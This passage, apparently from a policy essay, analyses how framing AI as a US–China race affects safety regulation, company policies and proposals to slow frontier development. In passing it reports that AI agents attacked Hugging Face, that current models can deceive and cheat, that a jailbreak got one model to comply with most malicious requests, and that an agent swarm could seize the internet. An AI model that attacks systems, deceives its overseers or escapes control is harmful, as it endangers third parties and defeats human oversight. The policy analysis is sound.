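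Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20% both can wait. Research that reduced that chance from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back, which could raise the total risk. This is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be deploying their riskiest systems.

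### When disaster is worse than defeat

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a rival with maximum enmity, which is a strange limit if the disaster is human extinction. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this limit. Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit from a safe victory.

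In the model, whether a state should pause or race depends heavily on what its rival does. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once the harm from losing control is at least 1.6 units. If the rival races, the harm has to reach about 8.9 units. Between those figures, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, which is called a trust dilemma.

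If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A pause would then make sense even to leaders who were less afraid of losing control. Describing AI as a contest for the future of freedom has the opposite effect, because it makes the winner's advantage look larger. Descriptions that also leave out loss of control, as Altman's two futures do, make racing look less dangerous.

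*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait or deploy. The race therefore doesn't slow, however terrible the catastrophe would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's own restraint makes the world safer, because a state that pauses might still win, and its AI would then be safe. In the preemption model, waiting achieves nothing if a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, and better warnings about the danger would not help.

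### Races in which each side can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down on the condition that a rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

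If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is not stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate risk, either can happen. For example, suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year, safety research advances at half the firms' full speed, and the firms start level with it. Both then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least 2% a year.

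Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The 2013 warning about too much information therefore may not apply to a race in which developers can observe and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China, but they model firms that care about profit. A government that feared for its political system might keep racing at a level of risk that would make a company stop.

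Armstrong and colleagues recognize that coordination could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, but their model cannot represent a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the trailing state gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The leader would also have to hand technology to a rival it may have described as a threat to freedom.

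## How the framing is used against safety measures

### The Regulation Sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea that any safety rule helps the rival "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept this idea believe that developing AI a month sooner does more for national security than reducing risk through oversight could, so they think governments should "win first, tidy up later".

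Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of an AI disaster by *r*, and a disaster would do harm *D*. The rule also causes a delay, which raises by *q* the chance that the rival gets ahead, and the rival's lead would do harm *L*. By this reasoning, the rule is worth having if *rD* is greater than *qL*.

As a hypothetical example, a safety rule might cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points and raise a rival's chance of leading by one. The rule does four times as much good as harm if the rival's lead would be half as bad as a disaster, but more harm than good if it would be three times as bad. A speaker can therefore turn people against a safety rule by making the rival's lead sound worse, without saying anything about the rule itself.

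Abiri doesn't ask whether China is really racing or whether American talk provokes it. He accepts the rivalry and asks whether dropping safeguards would make a country more secure. He thinks it would do so only if three assumptions hold:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first makes a country safer even if it deploys AI with few safeguards.

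### Abiri's objections

Leads in AI have been short. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper computing, openly released models, leaks, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

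Some of Abiri's figures probably exaggerate how much the gap between the countries has narrowed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but an exam cannot distinguish between two models that both score near the top. A short lead could also be enough if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would be decisive within a few months. Abiri accepts that the value of a temporary lead depends on what a country can do with it.

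Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies try out new products under supervision and cut their authorization time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri admits that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

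These cases show that regulators can work faster, but not that their rules cause no delay. Ten months is quick for a drug but very slow for an AI model, particularly if leads last only months. Abiri offers little evidence from AI itself, and one survey he presents as early data on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. Still, many proposed safeguards would hardly delay a release, because a company can publish its safety plan or report an accident while its engineers keep working.

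The security argument is stronger, because it should persuade even someone who cares only about beating China. A developer that neglects security to be first may end up building a system for its rival. Outsiders leaked Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, and a more dangerous model could leak the same way. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that American agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. A rule requiring American laboratories to protect their models better would slow those laboratories a little, but it could slow their imitators much more.

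Abiri also considers the objection that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems, which strict rules might prevent anyone from building. He answers with the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some genetic engineering experiments agreed on levels of containment before resuming them. Decades of research followed without a documented threat to public health. Asilomar is less reassuring about rivals, because the biologists' guidelines did nothing to stop the Soviet Union, which was starting a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

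### Cruz's hearing on winning the race

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a nearly pure version of the argument in May 2025. His committee announced a hearing on how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance (*Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). At the hearing, Cruz said that the country leading in AI would shape the global order and that the United States could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation (transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

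Cruz's main target was Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he accused of preparing the way for audits, risk assessments and certification. Trump had already revoked it in January, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, so its repeal removed a safeguard. But the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which promised the repeal, had complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as lost innovation. Cruz made similar complaints and mocked the idea of testing AI for discrimination.

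Cruz relied on China to make the matter urgent, but China's political system played no part in his case, and he did not mention democracy or autocracy in his opening statement. His cautionary example was Europe, which would be on America's side in a contest between democracies and autocracies. He spent more time criticizing Europe than China. He asked whether America would choose "entrepreneurial freedom" or Europe's "command and control policies", and blamed regulation for Europe's small share of investment in AI start-ups.

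Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that America had to beat China, but she used the race to argue for more government involvement. She said she was "all for winning", then asked Congress to pass bills on technical standards and education that had stalled the year before. She also spoke of winning against China and "a closed system", though the openness she wanted was in technology.

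After the hearing, Cruz said that losing to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). The same day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, endorsed his position in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), calling for "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation". The Chamber's members would have to comply with any new rules, so it had reason to welcome his argument whatever China was doing. That September, Cruz promoted his SANDBOX Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee described as a way to help developers held back by outdated federal regulations.

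### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI regulations for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the moratorium. This warning framed AI as a race between nations, since it would have made as much sense if China were a democracy.

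Companies also had a business reason to want the moratorium, which would have applied even without a Chinese competitor. A developer that sells across the country would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In March, OpenAI had complained to the White House about a "patchwork" of regulations, which it said could slow innovation and undermine American leadership. Google had asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

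The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Even so, warnings about China were not enough to keep a majority behind it in a chamber that Trump's party controlled. Some Republicans cared more about keeping state protections for children and musicians. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

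### Where democracy language does appear

Companies appeal to democracy more often than these politicians did. Abiri cites two statements from 2023. A leading technology trade group warned at a Senate hearing that excessive regulation would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage, and Dario Amodei told senators that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

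He also describes the case where democracy language coincided most closely with the loss of a restriction. In February 2025 Google declared that "democracies should lead" in AI and dropped its 2018 pledge not to use the technology for weapons. The appeal to democracy offered Google's employees and customers around the world a moral reason to accept weapons work for one side, which an appeal to a national race could not have done as well. But Google could also expect to earn money from military contracts. The pledge also restricted how people used AI rather than requiring anyone to test whether it was safe.

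### The refusals of September 2026

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Bloomberg thought he was responding to Americans who were angry about data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

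Taken literally, Bessent's first remark means that a Chinese lead would do unlimited harm, so no safeguard could be worth any delay. His remark about pausing assumes that American restraint could never influence China. Yet he didn't act as if he fully believed either claim. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said in May that the two governments were discussing precautions, and that China was interested because of America's lead. Later in September, he and China's vice premier discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*.

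Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. When Trump was asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. If so, he was claiming that a lead would itself make AI safer, though he did not explain how.

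On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it. This presents critics of AI as helping a foreign power, whatever their reasons. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes another post in which he blamed the backlash on America's large lead.

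Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, linked regulation to defeat most directly. He said that "if Congress just races in" with emergency rules, "we will lose the race to China". He still wanted some guardrails and preferred that companies take the lead in making AI safer, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). In the remarks quoted, none of the three men mentioned democracy or said that China's form of government was the problem.

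They also had concerns other than China. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) notes that AI had become a liability before November's elections, with many voters opposed to new data centres. Technology shares slipped that Monday at the prospect of a slower build-out. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed a new regulatory framework with an argument that did not rely on China. He told Amodei and Sam Altman that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and suggested that they really feared being sued if their products enabled a cyberattack.

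The administration had itself held back an American developer. Scribner reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Officials who believed that every month of delay helped China would have found that hard to justify. Trump seems to object more to limits on his own discretion than to delay, since he boasted in the same post of his "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. By the end of the month he had also signed a safety accord with six technology companies. MercoPress reported that the accord was voluntary, so it left his discretion intact.

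### What the companies' own policies allow

AI companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what protections those models need. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, the company said it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

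OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause does not mention China, autocracies or national security, and a careless release by an American company such as Google could trigger it as easily as one by a Chinese company such as DeepSeek.

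Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar clause by October 2024. It allowed weaker safeguards if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit how dangerous AI had become and to press the American government to regulate. This made a race a reason for regulation, the reverse of the Regulation Sacrifice.

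Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. As Semafor describes it, this condition also concerns competitors in general, with no special rule for autocracies.

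OpenAI's clause is based on the assumption that withholding a dangerous ability does little good once someone else has released it. Anthropic's change is based on a different assumption, that a careful developer who stops will lose ground to less careful ones. This is much closer to the Regulation Sacrifice. Amodei's belief that democracies must lead could make falling behind seem worse, and so make a pause harder to accept, but a company would also worry about falling behind an American rival with lower standards.

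Commercial competition explains these clauses at least as well as fear of China does. Abiri cites a CNAS report that found competition over ChatGPT pushed companies to compromise their safety standards, and the best-known companies involved were American. Altman appeared to acknowledge this pressure in September 2026, when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as AP reports. That fits the enmity model, in which an American laboratory's most important rival may be another American one.

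### Laws and pauses that went ahead

California and New York passed safety laws for advanced AI despite the warnings about China. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Both laws are milder than SB 1047, the California bill whose opponents had warned that it would let China take the lead. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and does not require developers to have their models tested before release. Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how people used them. He signed SB 53 a year later, when talk of a race with China was at least as common. The China argument may still have helped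 to lower legislators' ambitions.

Companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported.

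These pauses are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies in a race never give up time. They are also evidence against the commercial explanation, because each company risked falling behind its American competitors. But the pauses were short or partial, and they followed alarming behaviour by the companies' own systems. A developer that accepts a two-week delay after an accident may still refuse a six-month delay to prevent one.

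China's rules undermine the claim that it develops AI without restraint. Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that China would "obviously not" hamper its companies in the same way. But since August 2023 China has required security assessments and filings for generative AI services offered to the public. Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

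Much of this review enforces censorship, because services have to uphold "core socialist values", so it may do little to prevent loss of control. The Chinese government also softened the rules before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that AI output be accurate. Abiri treats this as a limited Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. Even the softened rules were stricter than anything in American federal law, yet Chinese models narrowed the gap with American models in the following 18 months. They might have narrowed it faster without the rules, but the rules clearly didn't stop them from competing.

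### How much of the loosening the framing explains

| Case | Language | Result | Another likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | National leadership | Safeguard lost | Partisan opposition |
| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | Democracy | Pledge dropped | Military contracts |
| OpenAI's revised framework, April 2025 | Any developer | Weaker safeguards allowed under conditions | Commercial competition |
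| Cruz's hearing, May 2025 | National race | Bill to ease federal rules | Dislike of regulation |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | National race | Removed by the Senate | The cost of differing state rules |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Any competitor | Pledge to pause dropped | Commercial competition |
| Trump and Bessent, September 2026 | National race | Calls for a slowdown rejected | Data centres and elections |

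Google's pledge is the only case in the table where the stated reason was mainly about democracy. The politicians appealed to a race between countries, and the company policies apply to any competitor. The emphasis on democracy may have helped create the sense of danger that politicians draw on, but these cases don't show that it did.

Race language more generally probably had some effect on federal policy. It gave Trump, Cruz and Johnson a more appealing reason to oppose regulation than saving companies money, and it may have persuaded colleagues who had no stake in the industry. It was probably not decisive, because all three men had other reasons to oppose regulation. The effect could be larger than is apparent from the record, since legislators who expect to be accused of helping China may never introduce a bill.

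Other politicians used the same rivalry to argue for safeguards. While launching a plan for American AI legislation in 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the CCP could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. In his farewell address, Biden said that America had to lead and also called for safeguards. Fear of China therefore pushes politicians towards weaker rules only if they also believe that rules would slow America down. Cruz and Johnson believed that about regulation well beyond AI safety.

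## The reply that a democratic lead buys time for safety

Supporters of a democratic lead can agree with critics that close competition makes developers careless, and conclude that the competition should be less close. A developer two years ahead can spend three months repairing a faulty model and still be first, while a developer two months ahead cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. A longer lead also makes the leader safer in the enmity model, provided enmity doesn't grow with the lead.

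### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest recent case for a democratic lead. It describes two scenarios for competition with China in 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so Chinese laboratories don't match a major American advance from that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States hasn't closed the gaps in its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

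Anthropic fears automated repression and Chinese military power, but it also makes an argument about safety. If the United States and China are nearly level in AI, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Critics of racing describe the same mechanism.

Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. But in Stafford and Trager's model of a technology-sharing deal, a gap can be too large for a deal as well as too small.

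Part of the case for a democratic lead is that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead if the worry is misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still pursue the wrong goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

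### Slowing by the length of the lead

The May paper explains how to get a lead but contains no proposal to slow down. Four months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained how to spend one. He gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

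1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outsiders, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Competition law can forbid such agreements, so governments may have to grant exemptions, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.
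3. **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments where they can deal with the risk of secret cheating. For China, Amodei describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

According to a rule that Bauschard (2026) paraphrases in *The Race to What?*, the democracies can slow down without China only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the CCP.

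Under this rule, the time gained for safety work cannot exceed the lead if Chinese laboratories never slow down. Suppose American laboratories are seven months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese laboratories keep going at full speed. The Chinese catch up after 14 months. By then the Americans have made the progress they would otherwise have made in seven months, so they have gained seven months for safety work. Stopping completely for seven months would gain the same amount.

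Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead would not provide that much time, but the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's first scenario would.

### What changed in Part 2

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed making much of the second step law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development.

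Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

The third step changed least. Amodei welcomed the new incident hotline between Washington and Beijing but still opposed loosening export controls. He again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He made no exception for China, so in principle he considers building unsafe AI worse than losing the lead.

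In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei to go further and say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show whether China is his only objection to a pause or one of several.

### How long the lead is

A country that can slow down only by the length of its lead needs to know how long that lead is. The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch uses public release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, so ChinaTalk's writer adds about two months to the estimate. In Part 2, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according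 to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These estimates all show a lead, but they are too rough to use in the rule. A nine-month slowdown would leave the United States three months ahead if its lead is 12 months, but three months behind if its lead is six. A company that wanted to release a model early would also have an incentive to say that the lead had shrunk, and outsiders could not easily check what either country's laboratories had yet to release.

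Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, asks what kind of lead is meant. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. For safety, it is sensible to measure the lead by the ability of the most advanced models, because the most capable system is probably the most dangerous. This is a poor measure of military power, however, because an army of AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, which a lead in models does not directly supply.

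### What copying does to the lead

American companies have much more computing power than their lead suggests. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation, or training on a rival's answers, cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

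Chinese laboratories also save money by following American companies. They can buy training data a few months later at a lower price, and they can read about techniques that have already worked.

Anthropic wants to stop illicit copying and keep Chinese companies from getting American computing power through smuggling or renting. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips they rent in Southeast Asian data centres, which current rules don't cover.

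Blocking distillation is difficult. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and thinks its new safeguards have cut the data that attackers collect by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk also describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, more than nine times as many as Anthropic had attributed to three other Chinese companies in February.

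Chinese copying of American work shortens the American lead, but it also means that the United States loses less of that lead by slowing down. Suppose copying gives Chinese laboratories six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. The Chinese laboratories then have roughly six months less of new American work to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing the lead, even if China agreed to nothing. If so, Amodei's rule is too strict, because it treats China's speed as independent of America's.

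If Anthropic prevented all copying, the lead might grow to 13 months, but Chinese laboratories would no longer slow down when American ones did. Each month American laboratories spent on safety would then shorten the lead by more than it does now.

Limits on computing power might also shorten the American lead less than expected. If 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, one doubling adds a little over three months. American laboratories would then lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power.

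None of these estimates covers the theft of a finished model, which could erase most of the lead in a day. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The fixes are useful, but a spy may have had many weaknesses to exploit before they were made.

### Whether the leader would spend it on safety

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and the laboratories are still releasing models, each far better than the last. The lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms, but Anthropic does not describe any laboratory slowing down. A company could follow the May paper's advice for years without giving up any of its lead for safety.

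American companies probably had a larger lead in early 2024, judging by Chatbot Arena scores, and there is little sign that they used it to slow down. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. The argument is reasonable, but the case for a lead still depends more on companies' promises than on their record.

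Anthropic has since done some of what it promised. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic also adopted a short version of the proposed speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add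 at most 84 days.

Under the proposed law, a 90-day wait for each of three generations of models would add up to nine months, which is more than Epoch's estimate of the entire lead. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. Even so, Congress would have to decide how much of the lead to give up, which the 14-day experiment does not address.

Competition among American companies makes it harder to use the country's lead to slow down for safety. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors long before it uses up the country's lead over China. The reply therefore depends on Amodei's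 second step, in which companies agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

Max Tegmark's criticism of the entente strategy goes further. In 2024 he called the contest a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, the first country to build it loses along with everyone else, and a lead only affects where the disaster begins. He would rather each government set safety standards for its own companies, out of self-interest, and those companies build AI tools that people can control. For example, a system that only diagnoses cancer could save lives but couldn't take over a data centre.

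Amodei now agrees with Tegmark that AI is improving faster than people's ability to control it. They mainly disagree about how hard the control problem is. A two-year lead could be worth a great deal if researchers need 18 months to learn how to control superintelligence, but it would only delay the disaster if they need ten years. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and nobody else has a reliable estimate of the difficulty either.

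### How a growing lead might look to Beijing

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It doesn't discuss whether China might act before the United States gained that advantage. Bauschard points to a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. An American lead meant to buy time for safety could therefore make Chinese leaders think they have little time left to act.

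In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang turned this fear into a theory of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it can control the AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it can't. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, then attack power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

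By this logic, the lead that Anthropic wants would be most likely to provoke an attack just as it became most useful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because they doubt that rivals would let it go ahead. They hope the threat of sabotage would discourage every state from trying to dominate. If it did, there would be more time for safety work without anyone needing a lead.

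Defenders of a lead can point out that Chinese sabotage might fail, because a company could restore its work from backups, and that the United States could retaliate. Even a large military lead does not always provoke an attack. The United States had stealth aircraft for decades before China did, and China did not bomb the factories that made them. But stealth aircraft did not threaten to make every Chinese weapon obsolete within two years, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects of superintelligence.

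Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, an American lead gives China less reason to attack, which helps defenders of this reply. But a Chinese lead would also be less disastrous for the United States, so the democracies could risk slowing down by more than their lead. It is hard to argue that a short lead would be decisive only if China held it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed, so a country that raced to get ahead could lose some of the safety that it wanted the lead to provide.

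China could also respond to a slowdown at American laboratories by speeding up. A New Indian Express columnist compares Amodei's plan to a case in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints. He says that greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, makes the follower stop sprinting. He counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If he has the model right, sharing a full account of the Hugging Face attack might protect a slower American industry better than another chip restriction.

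### The same case without democracy

The safety argument for a lead does not depend on the competitor's political system. If the closest competitor were in a democracy such as Japan and two months behind, American companies would still feel pressure to cut their tests short, as they already do from one another.

The remedy would probably be different, though. Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on common limits. He doesn't propose that Anthropic get two years ahead of Google so that it has time to be careful. With China, he wants democracies to protect their lead and to coordinate only "to the extent this is possible". The democracy-versus-autocracy framing helps to decide which competitors to negotiate with and which to stay ahead of. One practical reason for treating China differently is that an American evaluator can work inside Google more easily than inside DeepSeek. But that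 reason is about verification, and it would apply to any country that kept inspectors out.

In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He thinks projects associated with the CCP would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason concerns how laboratories behave, which could change without a change of government. The second has more to do with political systems, but people who see AI as a race between nations can also fear foreign domination.

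Others have argued more narrowly for American leadership, in mostly national terms. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that America would "out-compete" China commercially and militarily. He also praised American freedom and transparency, but said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if the two sides could verify it. Someone who agrees with him can want the United States to lead in ordinary AI without wanting it to race for superintelligence.

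Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" instead, but the contest is still between democracies and authoritarian regimes.

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about export controls. He objects to giving the Chinese threat so much prominence in an appeal for joint restraint, and would rather stress the dangers that the United States and China both face. Anthropic could take that advice and keep nearly all of its safety argument. The argument would lose some of its appeal to allies, who have less reason to help build a purely American lead than a democratic one.

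## What the framing does to US–China talks on AI

### The trust dilemma

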